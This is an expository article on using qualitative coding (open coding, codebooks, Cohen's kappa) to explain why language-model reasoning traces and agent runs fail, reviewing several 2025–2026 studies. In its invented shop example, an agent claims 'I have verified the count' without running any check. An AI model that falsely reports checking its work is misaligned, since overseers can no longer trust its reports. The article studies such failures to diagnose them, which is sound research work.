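# Qualitative coding of reasoning traces and agent logs to explain AI failures

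## Coding, intermediate text and what counts as an explanation

In qualitative coding, a reader attaches short labels, or codes, to passages of text and then groups the codes into categories. Social scientists developed the method for interviews and field notes. Artificial intelligence researchers now apply it to intermediate text, which is everything a language model writes between receiving a task and giving its output, hoping to learn why some attempts fail. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, usually score only the result, so the intermediate text is the obvious place to look for more information.

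In an invented example, an agent (a language model that can act through software tools) has to use a shop's order file to find out how many orders the shop shipped in March. It answers 412. The right answer is 389, so the grading program marks the answer "wrong", and the score gives no further information. Someone who reads the record of the run finds that the file has separate columns for order date and shipping date, and that the agent counted by order date. The agent later came across a summary sheet with the figure 389 but assumed the sheet was out of date. The record offers two possible explanations for the failure, the wrong column and the dismissed warning, and reading alone does not show which of them mattered.

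### What a model writes, and who can read it

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning a model produces before its final answer. Models also write plans, progress notes for the user, tool calls (such as commands to open a file or run code) and, when several agents share a job, messages to one another. A trajectory is the full record of one agent run: the model's text, its actions and what the environment returned. The model did not write the returned material, but a coder almost always needs it. In the shop example, only the column names returned from the file show that the agent had a choice and could make the wrong one.

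A reasoning trace is technically ordinary output. The programmer Armin Ronacher illustrates this with gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. The model produces a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, then its reasoning, then another marker for the final answer, and a parser sends the reasoning to a separate stream. Anyone who runs such a model can read the whole trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets out conventions for passing the trace on and says that the company's hosted models will not offer this for now.

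Customers of hosted models see less of the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to reasoning in the Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 provide it only on request. OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and supplies summaries on request, and Google offers summaries of the raw thoughts of its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models. Asking a model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is unreliable, since several Claude models may refuse. Developers do see tool calls in full when their own software has to carry them out, and both Anthropic and OpenAI also have ways of showing progress notes.

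All this limits what an outsider's codes can describe. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, which may be enough for a coder who wants to know what approach the model took. A coder interested in hesitation, or in a check that the model began and then dropped, may end up coding the summariser's choices. If a summary of the shop run had left out that the agent came across the figure 389, the reader would see a wrong column and no sign that the agent could have caught it. Even a complete trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, a separate problem that researchers discuss as faithfulness.

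### Coding a trace line by line

Here is the shop run again, shortened, with a coder's first labels beside it.

| Line | What the run contains | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I need the number of orders shipped in March." | restates the task |
| 2 | Opens the file; the columns are order_id, ordered_on, shipped_on | inspects the data |
| 3 | "Two date columns. I'll filter on ordered_on." | picks a column without giving a reason |
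| 4 | Runs the filter, which returns 412 | counts |
| 5 | "The summary sheet has 389 for March. Odd." | notices a conflict |
| 6 | "The sheet is probably out of date. I'll keep 412." | explains a conflict away |
| 7 | "I have verified the count." | reports a check that is not in the run |
| 8 | "412" | answers |

Open coding means labelling text without a preset list of categories. Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, give an example from the study of illness. A patient describes spreading activities over the morning and resting between shaving and bathing, and the researcher labels this "pacing". The label stays close to the patient's words but is slightly more abstract, so it can also fit other patients.

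A coder can apply the code on line 3, "Picks a column without giving a reason", to any run without knowing whether the run failed or succeeded. "Picks the wrong column" would be shorter and also true, but a coder can only write it after seeing the right answer. Because that code already includes the outcome, it cannot help to explain it.

The coder then moves to other runs. Glaser's (1965) basic rule for sociologists, in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*, is to compare each incident with earlier incidents under the same code. Suppose the second run is a programming task in which a test fails and the model writes that the test is probably unreliable. That resembles line 6, so the coder reuses the code. In a third run the model writes the same thing about a failing test, but then reruns the test four times, and it passes on three of them. The code now covers both a model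 that guessed at an innocent explanation without checking it and one that tested its guess, so the coder splits it into "explains a conflict away unchecked" and "checks an explanation for a conflict". According to Corbin and Strauss, dividing a concept through comparison in this way makes it more precise.

After three or four incidents under one code, the coder starts to have ideas that distract from the labelling. Glaser's second rule is to stop coding at that point and write a memo. A memo on line 6 might read: "In all three runs the conflict turns up when the model already has a result. Would it treat the summary sheet differently if it saw the sheet first? Find runs where the second source comes early." The coder now has a reason to choose the next runs by the order of the sources, which sociologists call theoretical sampling. Unlike someone who studies nurses, someone who studies agents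 can also build tasks in which the summary sheet comes first.

Next the coder relates the codes to one another, a step that Corbin and Strauss call axial coding. They ask for the conditions under which something occurs, its context, the strategies people use and the consequences, so grouping similar codes under a heading is not enough. Lines 5, 6 and 7 could go into a category named "handling of contrary evidence". The condition is that a second source disagrees with a result the model already has, and the context is that this happens late in the run, when nobody has asked for a check. The strategies so far are dismissing the conflict and testing an explanation for it, and one consequence is that the first answer stands. When the coder fills in "consequence", the description becomes a causal account, even though the coder has still only read the text. A last stage, selective coding, ties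 the categories to one core category, and the result may be a theory of why agents fail.

Once the codes stop changing, the coder can turn them into a codebook, a list of codes with definitions and rules for applying them. Under the entry for line 6, the code might apply when the model mentions evidence against its current answer and offers a reason to disregard it, but takes no step to test that reason. The code would not apply when the model does not mention the evidence. This exclusion matters as much as the rest of the rule, because two coders would otherwise code such cases differently.

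Analysts stop reading for new codes at saturation, the point at which further data yield none. Glaser applied the idea category by category. Once incidents of a familiar kind add no new aspect to a category, the analyst stops coding them. If a new category turns up after hundreds of pages in a large study, he advises coding for it from there on, and going back over the earlier pages only if the category is central and fails to saturate. This saves much work in building a theory, but makes the coded material unsuitable for counting, because the coder has skipped incidents on purpose and the late categories have no entries in the early pages. Glaser notes that an analyst who also wants to count must code these incidents anyway. So to state that 30 per cent of failures show some failure mode (a named, recurring way in which runs go wrong), an analyst needs to make another pass over every run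 in the sample with the finished codebook.

### A method for finding hypotheses

Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed the approach in the 1960s while studying how hospital staff cared for dying patients. Nurses would remark that a patient was so young, or wonder what the children would do without her. Glaser and Strauss coded such remarks as appraisals of "social loss". By comparing them, they arrived at the idea that nurses revise the appraisal as they learn more about the patient, and that care varies with it. In the general method, which they named grounded theory, researchers build categories and hypotheses by repeatedly coding and comparing data. *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*, their 1967 book, emphasizes generating theory rather than verifying it, though they did not want to separate the two.

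Many psychologists instead use thematic analysis, a loose family of methods for finding patterns of meaning across texts. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke described the best-known version in 2006. Their version has no codebook and does not aim for consensus between coders, whereas in other versions researchers fix a codebook early and several people apply it independently. Readers can therefore tell little from the name alone about what a study's coders did.

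Glaser wrote that constant comparison cannot both discover a theory and provisionally test it, because the analyst gathers and codes only enough material to suggest a theory. The method also does not guarantee that two analysts with the same data will reach the same results. Glaser distinguished it from analytic induction, an older approach in which researchers look for the causes of one specific behaviour, such as embezzlement, and repeatedly test their theory against cases that do not fit. The question of why an agent failed is much closer to the kind that analytic induction addresses.

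Corbin and Strauss thought readers had taken the 1967 book too far in this direction. In their version, the researcher takes each hypothesis back to the field, looks for contrary evidence and revises the hypothesis until it fits all the data collected. By "verified" they mean increasingly plausible, and a single contrary case does not refute a hypothesis. If nurses usually comfort patients in pain and one nurse does not, the researcher asks what was different and writes the difference into the theory. This is a sensible way to improve an idea, but the final version has already been revised to fit the cases that might have counted against it, so a real test needs new ones. Corbin and Strauss add that social researchers can rarely recreate the original conditions of a study. People who study agents often can, by restoring a run to an earlier step, changing one thing and letting the agent continue,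 which is the idea behind counterfactual replay.

### How far two coders agree

Before testing a hypothesis about a code, it helps to know whether a second person with the same codebook would apply the code in the same places. The share of cases on which two people agree is a poor guide, because some agreement happens by chance. *Assessing Agreement Using Cohen's Kappa*, a University of York teaching page, has an example from medicine. Panel members judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate, and pairs of members agreed on 60 to 82.5 per cent of the cases. If each member had answered "appropriate" at random 80 per cent of the time, pairs would have agreed on 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

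Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, discounts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the coders reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two coders read 100 traces and mark those that fit the code "explains a conflict away unchecked". Both mark 20 traces, neither marks 60, only the first coder marks 10, and only the second marks the other 10. They agree on 80 traces, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder marks 30 traces in total. If they marked traces at random at that rate, both would mark a given trace with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and neither would mark it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore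 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

Kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly labelled "moderate", on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 without giving evidence for the cut-offs. Kappa also depends heavily on how rare the code is. If the coders split 10 and 10 as before, but both mark the code in only 2 traces and neither marks it in 78, they still agree on 80 traces out of 100, but chance agreement rises to about 0.79 and kappa falls to about 0.05. This matters in practice because some failure modes are rare, and a single kappa averaged over a whole codebook can hide codes on which the coders hardly agree. Braun and Clarke object that even a high kappa shows only that people have learned to code alike, which they could do with a badly conceived code.

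### Four claims in one label

A sentence such as "the agent failed because it explained a conflict away" can carry four different claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the text contains this pattern. For the shop run, line 6 is enough to show this. For a large set of runs, the relevant evidence is agreement between coders.

Someone may also mean that the pattern is more common in failures than in successes. To support that, a coder has to read successful runs as well, preferably without knowing which runs succeeded. Finding the pattern in 40 of 100 failures gives the claim little support if it also appears in 38 of 100 successes. This could easily happen, because summary sheets do go out of date. In a run where the sheet really was stale, the words on line 6 would be followed by a correct answer.

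A further claim is that the pattern predicts failure on new cases. The coder developed the codebook on the original runs, so a difference it shows between failures and successes in those runs may partly reflect how it was made. Researchers can test the claim by coding new runs before anyone looks at their scores. A pattern that predicts failure may still not cause it. Hard tasks might produce both more conflicting evidence and more wrong answers, in which case the code would only be an indicator of difficulty. It could still help pick out answers for a person to review.

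Most readers will take "because" to mean that removing the pattern would prevent the failure. Suppose a researcher restarts the shop agent from line 6, replacing the dismissal with a decision to look into the discrepancy. The agent might notice the other date column and answer 389, or it might recount by the same column and answer 412 again. It might also have reached 389 on a second attempt without the edit, since a model's output can vary between attempts. Correcting the column on line 3 seems more likely to fix the answer, but a comparison of failures with successes might miss this choice of column, because the code on that line, "picks a column without giving a reason", would also fit plenty of successful runs.

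## Hand-coded studies of reasoning traces

A trace that one model writes about one question is the simplest intermediate text to code, because it contains no tool results or messages from other agents. Outsiders could read few such traces from strong models until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with its traces open to anyone. OpenAI had earlier released its reasoning model o1 without showing the traces.

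### The parts of a DeepSeek-R1 trace

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, began by reading traces and looking for patterns that recurred. They could not use the model's line breaks as units, because the breaks did not line up with separate thoughts, so they divided the traces into four stages:

- In the problem definition, the model restates the task, often ending with a phrase such as "I need to find".
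- In the first decomposition, which the authors call the bloom cycle, it splits the problem into parts, works through them and reaches an interim answer.
- In the reconstruction cycles, which often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively", it goes back over an assumption or tries another approach. A trace can contain many of these.
- In the final decision, it expresses some confidence and settles on an answer.

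The team applied this scheme to 400 traces, 100 each from maths problems, questions with reliable or misleading background passages, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. GPT-4o labelled the traces using the team's rules and some hand-labelled examples, and the team inspected the results. The problem definition and the final decision were about the same length in all four groups. The groups differed mainly in the length of the reconstruction.

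In these cycles the model returned to assumptions it had already checked, which the authors called rumination, after the way a cow chews its cud. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The model quickly reaches the correct total of 3. It then checks whether "half that much" refers to the blue fibre, concludes that it does, considers other meanings, rules them out, and returns to the same question.

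To measure rumination they needed something a program could count. They took the proportion of five-word sequences in a trace that are repeats, and added a measure of how varied the vocabulary is:

diversity = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here N is the number of words in the trace and p(w) is the fraction of those words that are w. Scores range from 0, for a trace that repeats a single word, to 1, for a trace that never repeats a word. As maths problems got harder, repetition rose and diversity fell.

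These numbers only partly measure what the readers had noticed. A model that questions the same assumption in new words each time is ruminating, but this doesn't raise the repetition count, while a careful long calculation may repeat many phrases for good reason. Longer texts also tend to reuse more words and phrases, so some of the rise with difficulty could come from length alone. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, since repetition also varied between the four kinds of task without following how long the model reasoned. To check the counts directly, people could mark repeated reconsiderations in a sample of traces and see whether the two agree.

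### One trace and two hypotheses

Another problem in the same study is to count the ways eight people can sit around a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. Rotations count as the same seating, and the right answer is 720. The table condenses the extract the authors published. The third column has their labels, and the fourth has codes an open coder might write.

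| Cycle | What the model does | Published label | Possible open code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treats the three friends as one block and gets 120 × 6 = 720 | bloom | reaches an answer |
| 2 | Fixes Pierre's seat, gets 2 × 120 = 240, asks which answer is correct | rebloom | notices that two methods disagree |
| 13 | Fixes a seat again and gets 240 again | rumination | repeats a method unchanged |
| 18 | Starts on a general formula and drops it | abandonment | drops an idea untested |
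| 20 | Puts Rosa and Thomas on either side of Pierre and gets 480 | rebloom | states an assumption without questioning it |

The answer of 240 is too low because it counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the group. He can also sit at either end, so there are three positions for him, two orders for his friends and 120 arrangements of everyone else, which gives 720 again. In the extract, the model doesn't state its assumption that Pierre sits in the middle until cycle 20, and it doesn't question it there. A coder's memo might note that when two answers disagree, the model recalculates instead of comparing the assumptions behind the methods.

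One hypothesis from this trace is that re-checking causes the failure. The model had the right answer at the start, and each further cycle gave it another reason to abandon that answer. Similarly, Marjanović and colleagues suggest that one possible cause of the low accuracy of very long traces is that the model finds the solution and then wrongly rejects it.

Another hypothesis fits the whole table equally well: the model may never have properly understood the problem, 720 was one of several answers it might have produced first, and the re-checking is a symptom of that poor understanding. If the first answer had been 240, the same re-checking would look like a sensible attempt to recover. The two hypotheses could be tested by stopping the model at its first answer on a large set of problems. Accuracy should rise if re-checking causes the errors, but change little or fall if it is only a symptom.

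The paper also tested how the length of a trace relates to accuracy. For each of 30 hard competition problems, it sampled 50 traces and grouped them by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell. The difficulty of the problem cannot explain the fall, since the traces being compared all answer the same question. A bad start still could, because an attempt that begins in the wrong direction may both run longer and end in a wrong answer. Another experiment used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and made the model answer from reasoning that had been cut short. Nearly half of the text could be removed with little loss of accuracy. Much of the extra reasoning on these easy problems was therefore unnecessary, but there is no sign that it was harmful, since removing it did not raise accuracy.

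The four stages may also be specific to some models. Traces from Alibaba's Qwen3 follow them closely, while those from gpt-oss are much shorter and lack the reconstruction cycles. DeepSeek filtered the traces it used for training and had people correct some of them, so part of the pattern may reflect what its staff preferred.

### Locating the error

A coder needs a reference to judge whether a reasoning step is wrong, and when the task is to predict a program's output, running the program provides one. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to predict the outputs of 427 short Python programs. Each program had 12 inputs, some ordinary, some at the limits of what the program allows and some invalid. The models' accuracy ranged from 85 to 98 per cent, and the coders read only the failures.

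Three authors independently gave each failed trace two labels, one for the program statement where the reasoning first departed from the real execution and one for what went wrong overall. Three other authors reviewed the labels, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. They formed nine categories through open card sorting, in which each trace is a card and people group similar cards before naming the groups.

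Computation errors account for about 670 of the roughly 1,400 coded failures on valid inputs. In one trace, Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8 and carried the mistake through the rest of the program. Indexing errors, such as taking the wrong slice of a list, are second with 127. In 116 cases the model misreported a result it had reasoned out correctly, and in 113 it skipped statements. The paper's summary also ranks control-flow errors (mistakes about branches and loops) near the top, but they are seventh in its table. The remaining categories are misread inputs, misjudged library functions, unverified facts or logic, and invented results.

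These models may make more errors tracking values than following a program's structure. The programs they failed on had, on average, fewer possible paths through the code than the programs they succeeded on, which supports this hypothesis.

The researchers also tested whether repairing computation errors would fix the model's answers. For a sample of 439 errors, they wrote a line of Python for the step that the model had got wrong, ran it, and gave the model the result together with the correct part of its reasoning. The repair removed about 59 per cent of the errors, leaving 181. This is better evidence than a label alone that the computation error caused the failure, but some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt. The paper reports no comparison in which the models tried again from the same point without the corrected value. In some of the 181 remaining failures, the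 model had also misjudged a loop or branch, and in others it made a new mistake after receiving the right number.

A right answer can also come with faulty reasoning. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with reports on security flaws. In its opening example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classifies a function as vulnerable but attributes the flaw to the wrong call, `sprintf`. The actual flaw is in a call to `strncpy`, which copies text and here reads past the end of the available memory. The model describes the use of `strncpy` as "good practice". A developer who followed the report would probably fix the wrong line.

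For the main study, the authors collected 4,560 reports from ten models on 228 pieces of code, half of them vulnerable and half already patched. GPT-5 compared each explanation with the known cause of the flaw and judged the explanation wrong for 725 of the 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3 per cent). Two authors then coded 400 reports by hand, 200 with explanations that matched the known cause and 200 without. After a joint pilot on 40 reports, they coded the other 360 independently, with an agreement of 0.85 (kappa). Their codebook has 12 failure modes in four groups: looking at the wrong part of the code, misunderstanding what the code does, reasoning badly about it, and inventing or padding.

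GPT-5 applied the codebook to all 2,846 reports with a mismatched explanation, so the frequencies depend on how reliably it coded them. Misunderstood code and bad reasoning were the most common failures for every model. Models often ignored evidence against their conclusion, such as an existing safety check, or misread the logic inside a single function. The coded explanations were part of the models' structured answers, so they resemble reports written for a reader more than raw reasoning traces.

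While coding, the authors noticed that one error often led to another, as when a model misread a branch and then based a false claim about the cause on that misreading. They concluded that models have trouble keeping later steps consistent with earlier ones, and trained models to state which earlier steps each new step relies on. After this training, one small model's reasoning score with the basic prompt rose from 53.9 to 71.0. It is hard to say how much of the gain confirms the diagnosis, because the training also included thousands of worked examples and rewards for correct conclusions, and the score does not show which of the 12 failure modes became rarer.

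Another of their experiments tests the narrower idea that models respond to the surface of the code. The researchers renamed variables and inserted unused code in 100 small test programs without changing the flaws. With the basic prompt, the average reasoning score fell by 26.7 points. Changing the suspected cause and measuring the result provides evidence that hand-coding the traces cannot.

### Coding what is missing

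A programming task has many correct solutions, so coders can check a trace against the task's requirements but not against a single right path. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, gave 100 practical Python tasks to each of six models. The raw traces were long and hard to interpret, so the authors had the models set out their reasoning in numbered steps, about six per task on average.

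Twenty-one graduate students judged the resulting 600 step lists, with three students on each task. They marked whether each step was essential, whether it followed from the one before, and whether the list covered each requirement. The authors then open-coded the lists in which the students had found problems. Gaps in coverage affected 44.5 per cent of the 600 lists, unnecessary steps 33.5 per cent and faulty logic 7.5 per cent, and some lists had more than one of these problems. The most common specific problem was failure to consider unusual inputs, which appeared in about 32 per cent.

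The students' scores agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical ratings) between 0.86 and 0.93 for the average of three students. These figures do not cover the finer categories, which the authors settled among themselves. The students spent only 12 to 15 minutes on a task of six lists, or a little over two minutes per list.

A code for something missing is harder to interpret than a code for something present. In one task, the model had to calculate the correlation between numerical scores and letter grades. It wrote a sensible five-step plan, which the authors coded as lacking edge-case handling because no step checked for missing columns or non-numeric scores. The finished program might still have handled these cases, the tests might not have covered them, or the model might have considered them and left them out of the short plan. Completeness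 correlated only weakly with failure (−0.22 on the 14 hard tasks and −0.10 on the rest).

Xue and colleagues also changed the number of reasoning steps. They asked models to extend the reasoning behind failed attempts by 10 to 100 per cent. In one case a model went from six steps to nine, added a check for an empty file among other things, and passed. Across all tasks, though, success did not rise steadily with length. When they shortened successful reasoning by 10 to 30 per cent, models often still passed on ordinary tasks but rarely on hard ones. This second experiment included only attempts that had passed, so its curves start at 100 per cent and an unknown part of the drop is ordinary variation between attempts.

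### Hiding the answer from coders

The people who coded the program-execution traces knew that every one had ended in a wrong answer. A coder who knows this will keep looking until they find a mistake, and may overlook similar mistakes in successful traces or never read those traces at all. In the seating problem, such a coder might label cycle 2 "doubts a correct answer". This label has the same fault as "picks the wrong column" in the shop example, because it includes the outcome. A coder who did not know the answer would record only that two methods disagree.

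Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, came closest to this kind of outcome-blind coding. They asked six models multiple-choice questions, mostly about history and politics, in six languages, then translated the responses into English and removed the final answers. Evaluators read each question and the remaining reasoning, then chose the option the reasoning supported or marked the reasoning "inconclusive". If their choice differed from the model's answer, the reasoning did not support that answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

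The human part of the study is small. Two experts first read about 100 traces to draft the error categories, and the main round produced 72 annotations. Pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.70 on which answer the reasoning supported, but only 0.39 on whether the reasoning was coherent. The coders of the vulnerability reports, who had a known cause to compare each explanation with, reached 0.85. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but coders may find it easier to agree on where a text departs from a known answer than on whether it is sound, in which case a high kappa would be partly due to having a reference answer.

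A Llama model evaluated the larger set of about 66,000 responses. Depending on the model that wrote them, 1 to 3 per cent of the reasoning traces in English failed to support the answer, compared with 8.5 to 13 per cent in Korean. The evaluator most often flagged vague facts (24 per cent), unsupported claims (23 per cent) and illogical leaps (18 per cent). The authors concluded that models reason less soundly in languages with non-Latin scripts, even when their answers are right. Translation could also explain the difference, since a step in the argument can be lost when a trace is translated into English. A native speaker checked 30 translations from Spanish and found errors in two, but the authors describe no such check for Korean.

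Removing the last line does not hide everything, because a coder may already know the right answer to a history question, and many traces mention a likely answer long before the end. Coders also need to know what is correct to apply some codes, such as marking the first wrong step of a calculation. A team can address this by coding in two passes. In the first, coders label what the model does in a mixture of successful and failed traces, with the answers removed as far as possible. In the second, they receive the answers and locate the errors.

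### Diagnosing a long trace

All these coders had training, instructions or a shared codebook. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to work without one. Each read a trace containing errors and tried to follow it, find the wrong steps and explain them. Some began with the model's plan, others with its main assumptions or results, and one looked for mistakes in the repetitive passages. Several found the trace too long and poorly organised. Four could not connect premises to conclusions once the model started to branch and correct itself. Participants checked individual claims by searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

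The authors then built ReasonDiag, a tool that draws the links between steps and flags possible errors, and 16 people tried it on two traces. One trace was a 97-step calculation. A mathematics student traced its wrong answer to a subtraction where the model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands digit but then had not reduced that digit. The other trace was about baseball statistics. A machine-learning student noticed that the model first recalled a figure with "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established.

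Participants gave the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, though one said that finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". The study did not compare their diagnoses with those of people reading plain text, so the ratings show only that users felt helped. In a separate test on 13 traces, the tool found about 80 per cent of the errors that human annotators had marked, but about 70 per cent of the steps it flagged were not errors, so its flags needed a lot of checking.

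## Hand-coded studies of agent runs

When a model acts through tools, a wrong edit stays in the file and later steps build on it, so the resulting error may appear many steps, or several agents, after the original mistake. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. The program crashed in one file because it tried to take the first item of an empty sequence, and the agent added code there to handle the error. The fault was in another file, which should never have passed on an empty sequence. An annotator who looked only at the crash would also have attributed the failure to the wrong file.

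Errors in long runs also come in clusters. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a step in a software engineering run was wrong 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong step and 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct one. Some of this clustering may come from hard stretches of a task rather than from one error causing the next. Reasoning and planning accounted for 46 per cent of first mistakes but 35 per cent of all mistakes, while actions accounted for 24 per cent of first mistakes and 45 per cent of all mistakes. Which type of mistake appears most common therefore depends on whether a coder counts every mistake or only the first in each run. Agents still solved the task in about 30 per cent of the runs that contained a mistake.

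*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a full reading of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error entered at a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence of the error appeared in the trajectory before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. The shop run follows the same pattern, with the wrong column near the start and the summary sheet later. However, the readers knew that all these runs had failed, as did the coders of the program-execution traces.

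### Fourteen failure modes

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) produced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a set of codes that later studies often use for comparison. They began with five systems that work in different ways. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. In another system, built on a set of simulated apps called AppWorld, a supervisor agent talks to agents that each operate one app.

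Six experts read 150 trajectories from these systems using open coding, constant comparison and memos, and stopped at saturation. The trajectories averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. Even if no two experts read the same trajectory, 20 hours each allows 48 minutes per trajectory, or about five lines a second. Agent logs contain a lot of repeated prompts and program output, so skimming may lose little, but it probably favours conspicuous patterns such as repetition over subtle ones.

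Three experts then labelled small batches of trajectories with the draft codes, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until they agreed closely. The result was 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8 |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5 |
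| | Step repetition | Agents redo completed steps unnecessarily | 15.7 |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out and an agent reverts to an earlier state | 2.8 |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2 |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete data | 6.8 |
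| | Task derailment | Agents drift away from the task | 7.4 |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something others need | 0.85 |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9 |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what it reasoned | 13.2 |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is done | 6.2 |
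| | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of a check | 8.2 |
| | Incorrect verification | Agents check, but inadequately | 9.1 |

The shares come from 1,642 trajectories of seven systems. People annotated only 210 of them, and a language model applied most of the labels. The underlying models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are far behind those of late 2026, so the frequencies may be more out of date than the codes.

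The percentages appear to be shares of all the labels rather than of the runs, because they add up to 100 even though one run can have several failure modes. A separate count in the paper supports this. The annotating model found step repetition in 327 of the 400 runs that used open-weight models. Those 327 are a fifth of all 1,642 runs, so the proportion of runs with repeated steps must be higher than 15.7 per cent.

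A single mistake can also receive several labels. In one maths problem, John takes $10,000 to a market, and the question is how much he spends. The agents correctly calculate $4,500, but then work out how much he has left and answer $5,500. Cemri and colleagues coded this as both task derailment and missing verification.

### One symptom, three causes

In one AppWorld run, the supervisor agent had to give a username in a particular format. The phone app's agent didn't pass on this requirement and the supervisor didn't ask about it, so the logins failed repeatedly and the agents never completed the task. The run was coded as information withholding, though "fail to ask for clarification" would describe the supervisor's part equally well.

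The paper acknowledges that failures of this kind are hard to diagnose because missing information can have different causes. The phone agent may never have sent the login format, the supervisor may have ignored it, or the message may have dropped out of the supervisor's context (the text the model receives when it writes its next step). All three lead to the same failed logins, but they need different repairs: new instructions for the phone agent, new instructions for the supervisor, or a change to the software that manages memory. A coder can check the log to see whether the message was sent. To tell an ignored message from a lost one, the coder also needs the exact text the supervisor's model received before each login attempt, which a log of the conversation alone doesn't show.

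The paper's worked examples show how much the choice of label can vary. In three of the examples from HyperAgent, a system in which a Navigator agent searches a codebase and reports to a Planner, the Navigator comes up with a possible fix but doesn't tell the Planner. The authors' labels for one run include withholding. They labeled another as reasoning-action mismatch, and the third as disobeying the role, step repetition and a conversation reset. Choices like these may explain part of the gap in the table between withholding, which has the smallest share, and reasoning-action mismatch, which has the second largest.

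The category names imply causes. Calling step repetition a "system design issue" implies that a better design would prevent it. The annotating model found repetition in 96 of 100 ChatDev runs but only 35 runs of MetaGPT, another simulated software company, on the same programming tasks with the same Qwen model, which supports the name. But when CodeLlama, a weaker model, replaced Qwen in MetaGPT, the number rose to 99, so the underlying model matters too.

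Some failure modes are common even when the task succeeds. An annotating model labelled a set of ChatDev and MetaGPT runs without access to their outcomes. It found incorrect verification in 20 per cent of ChatDev's successes and 25 per cent of its failures. For MetaGPT, the figures were 16.7 and 27.8 per cent. Incorrect verification does no damage if the work is already right. The authors call withholding information and unawareness of termination conditions more "fatal" because these appeared only in failed runs. However, the percentages suggest groups of about 10 to 20 runs, so withholding probably appeared in only one run of each system.

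Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which agents discuss a question over several rounds. They found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of 500 successful debates and concluded that successful and failed debates differ more in whether the agents recover from mistakes than in whether they make a first one. They label a behaviour by its effect on the run. A drifting answer is a consensus failure if it makes the group's agreement unstable, and a recovery failure if it pulls the group away from a correct answer. Assigning the second label requires knowing which answer was correct, so some of the link between recovery failures and wrong answers follows from the definition.

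### Choosing the step to blame

MAST labels describe a run as a whole, but a developer repairing an agent usually needs to know where it went wrong. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) coded 170 failed runs in two passes. In the first, annotators marked every failure, meaning any point where the agent did not make progress towards a correct outcome. For each, they recorded the step number, a short open code and a reason. In the second, they looked for the critical failure, the earliest failure in the causal chain that the agent did not recover from.

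Only the critical failure determines the category of the run. There are nine:

- not following instructions or the plan
- inventing information
- making a malformed tool call
- misreading a tool's output
- misunderstanding the user's goal
- lacking information from the user
- attempting something no tool can do
- being blocked by a safety filter or a website
- a system fault, such as a service that can't be reached

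The annotators developed these failure categories on three kinds of task, then applied them unchanged to 45 runs from other datasets. In retail customer service, the most common critical failure was missing information from the user (33.3 per cent). This failure never occurred in the runs of Magentic-One, a general system for web and file tasks, where the most common was misread tool output (34.1 per cent).

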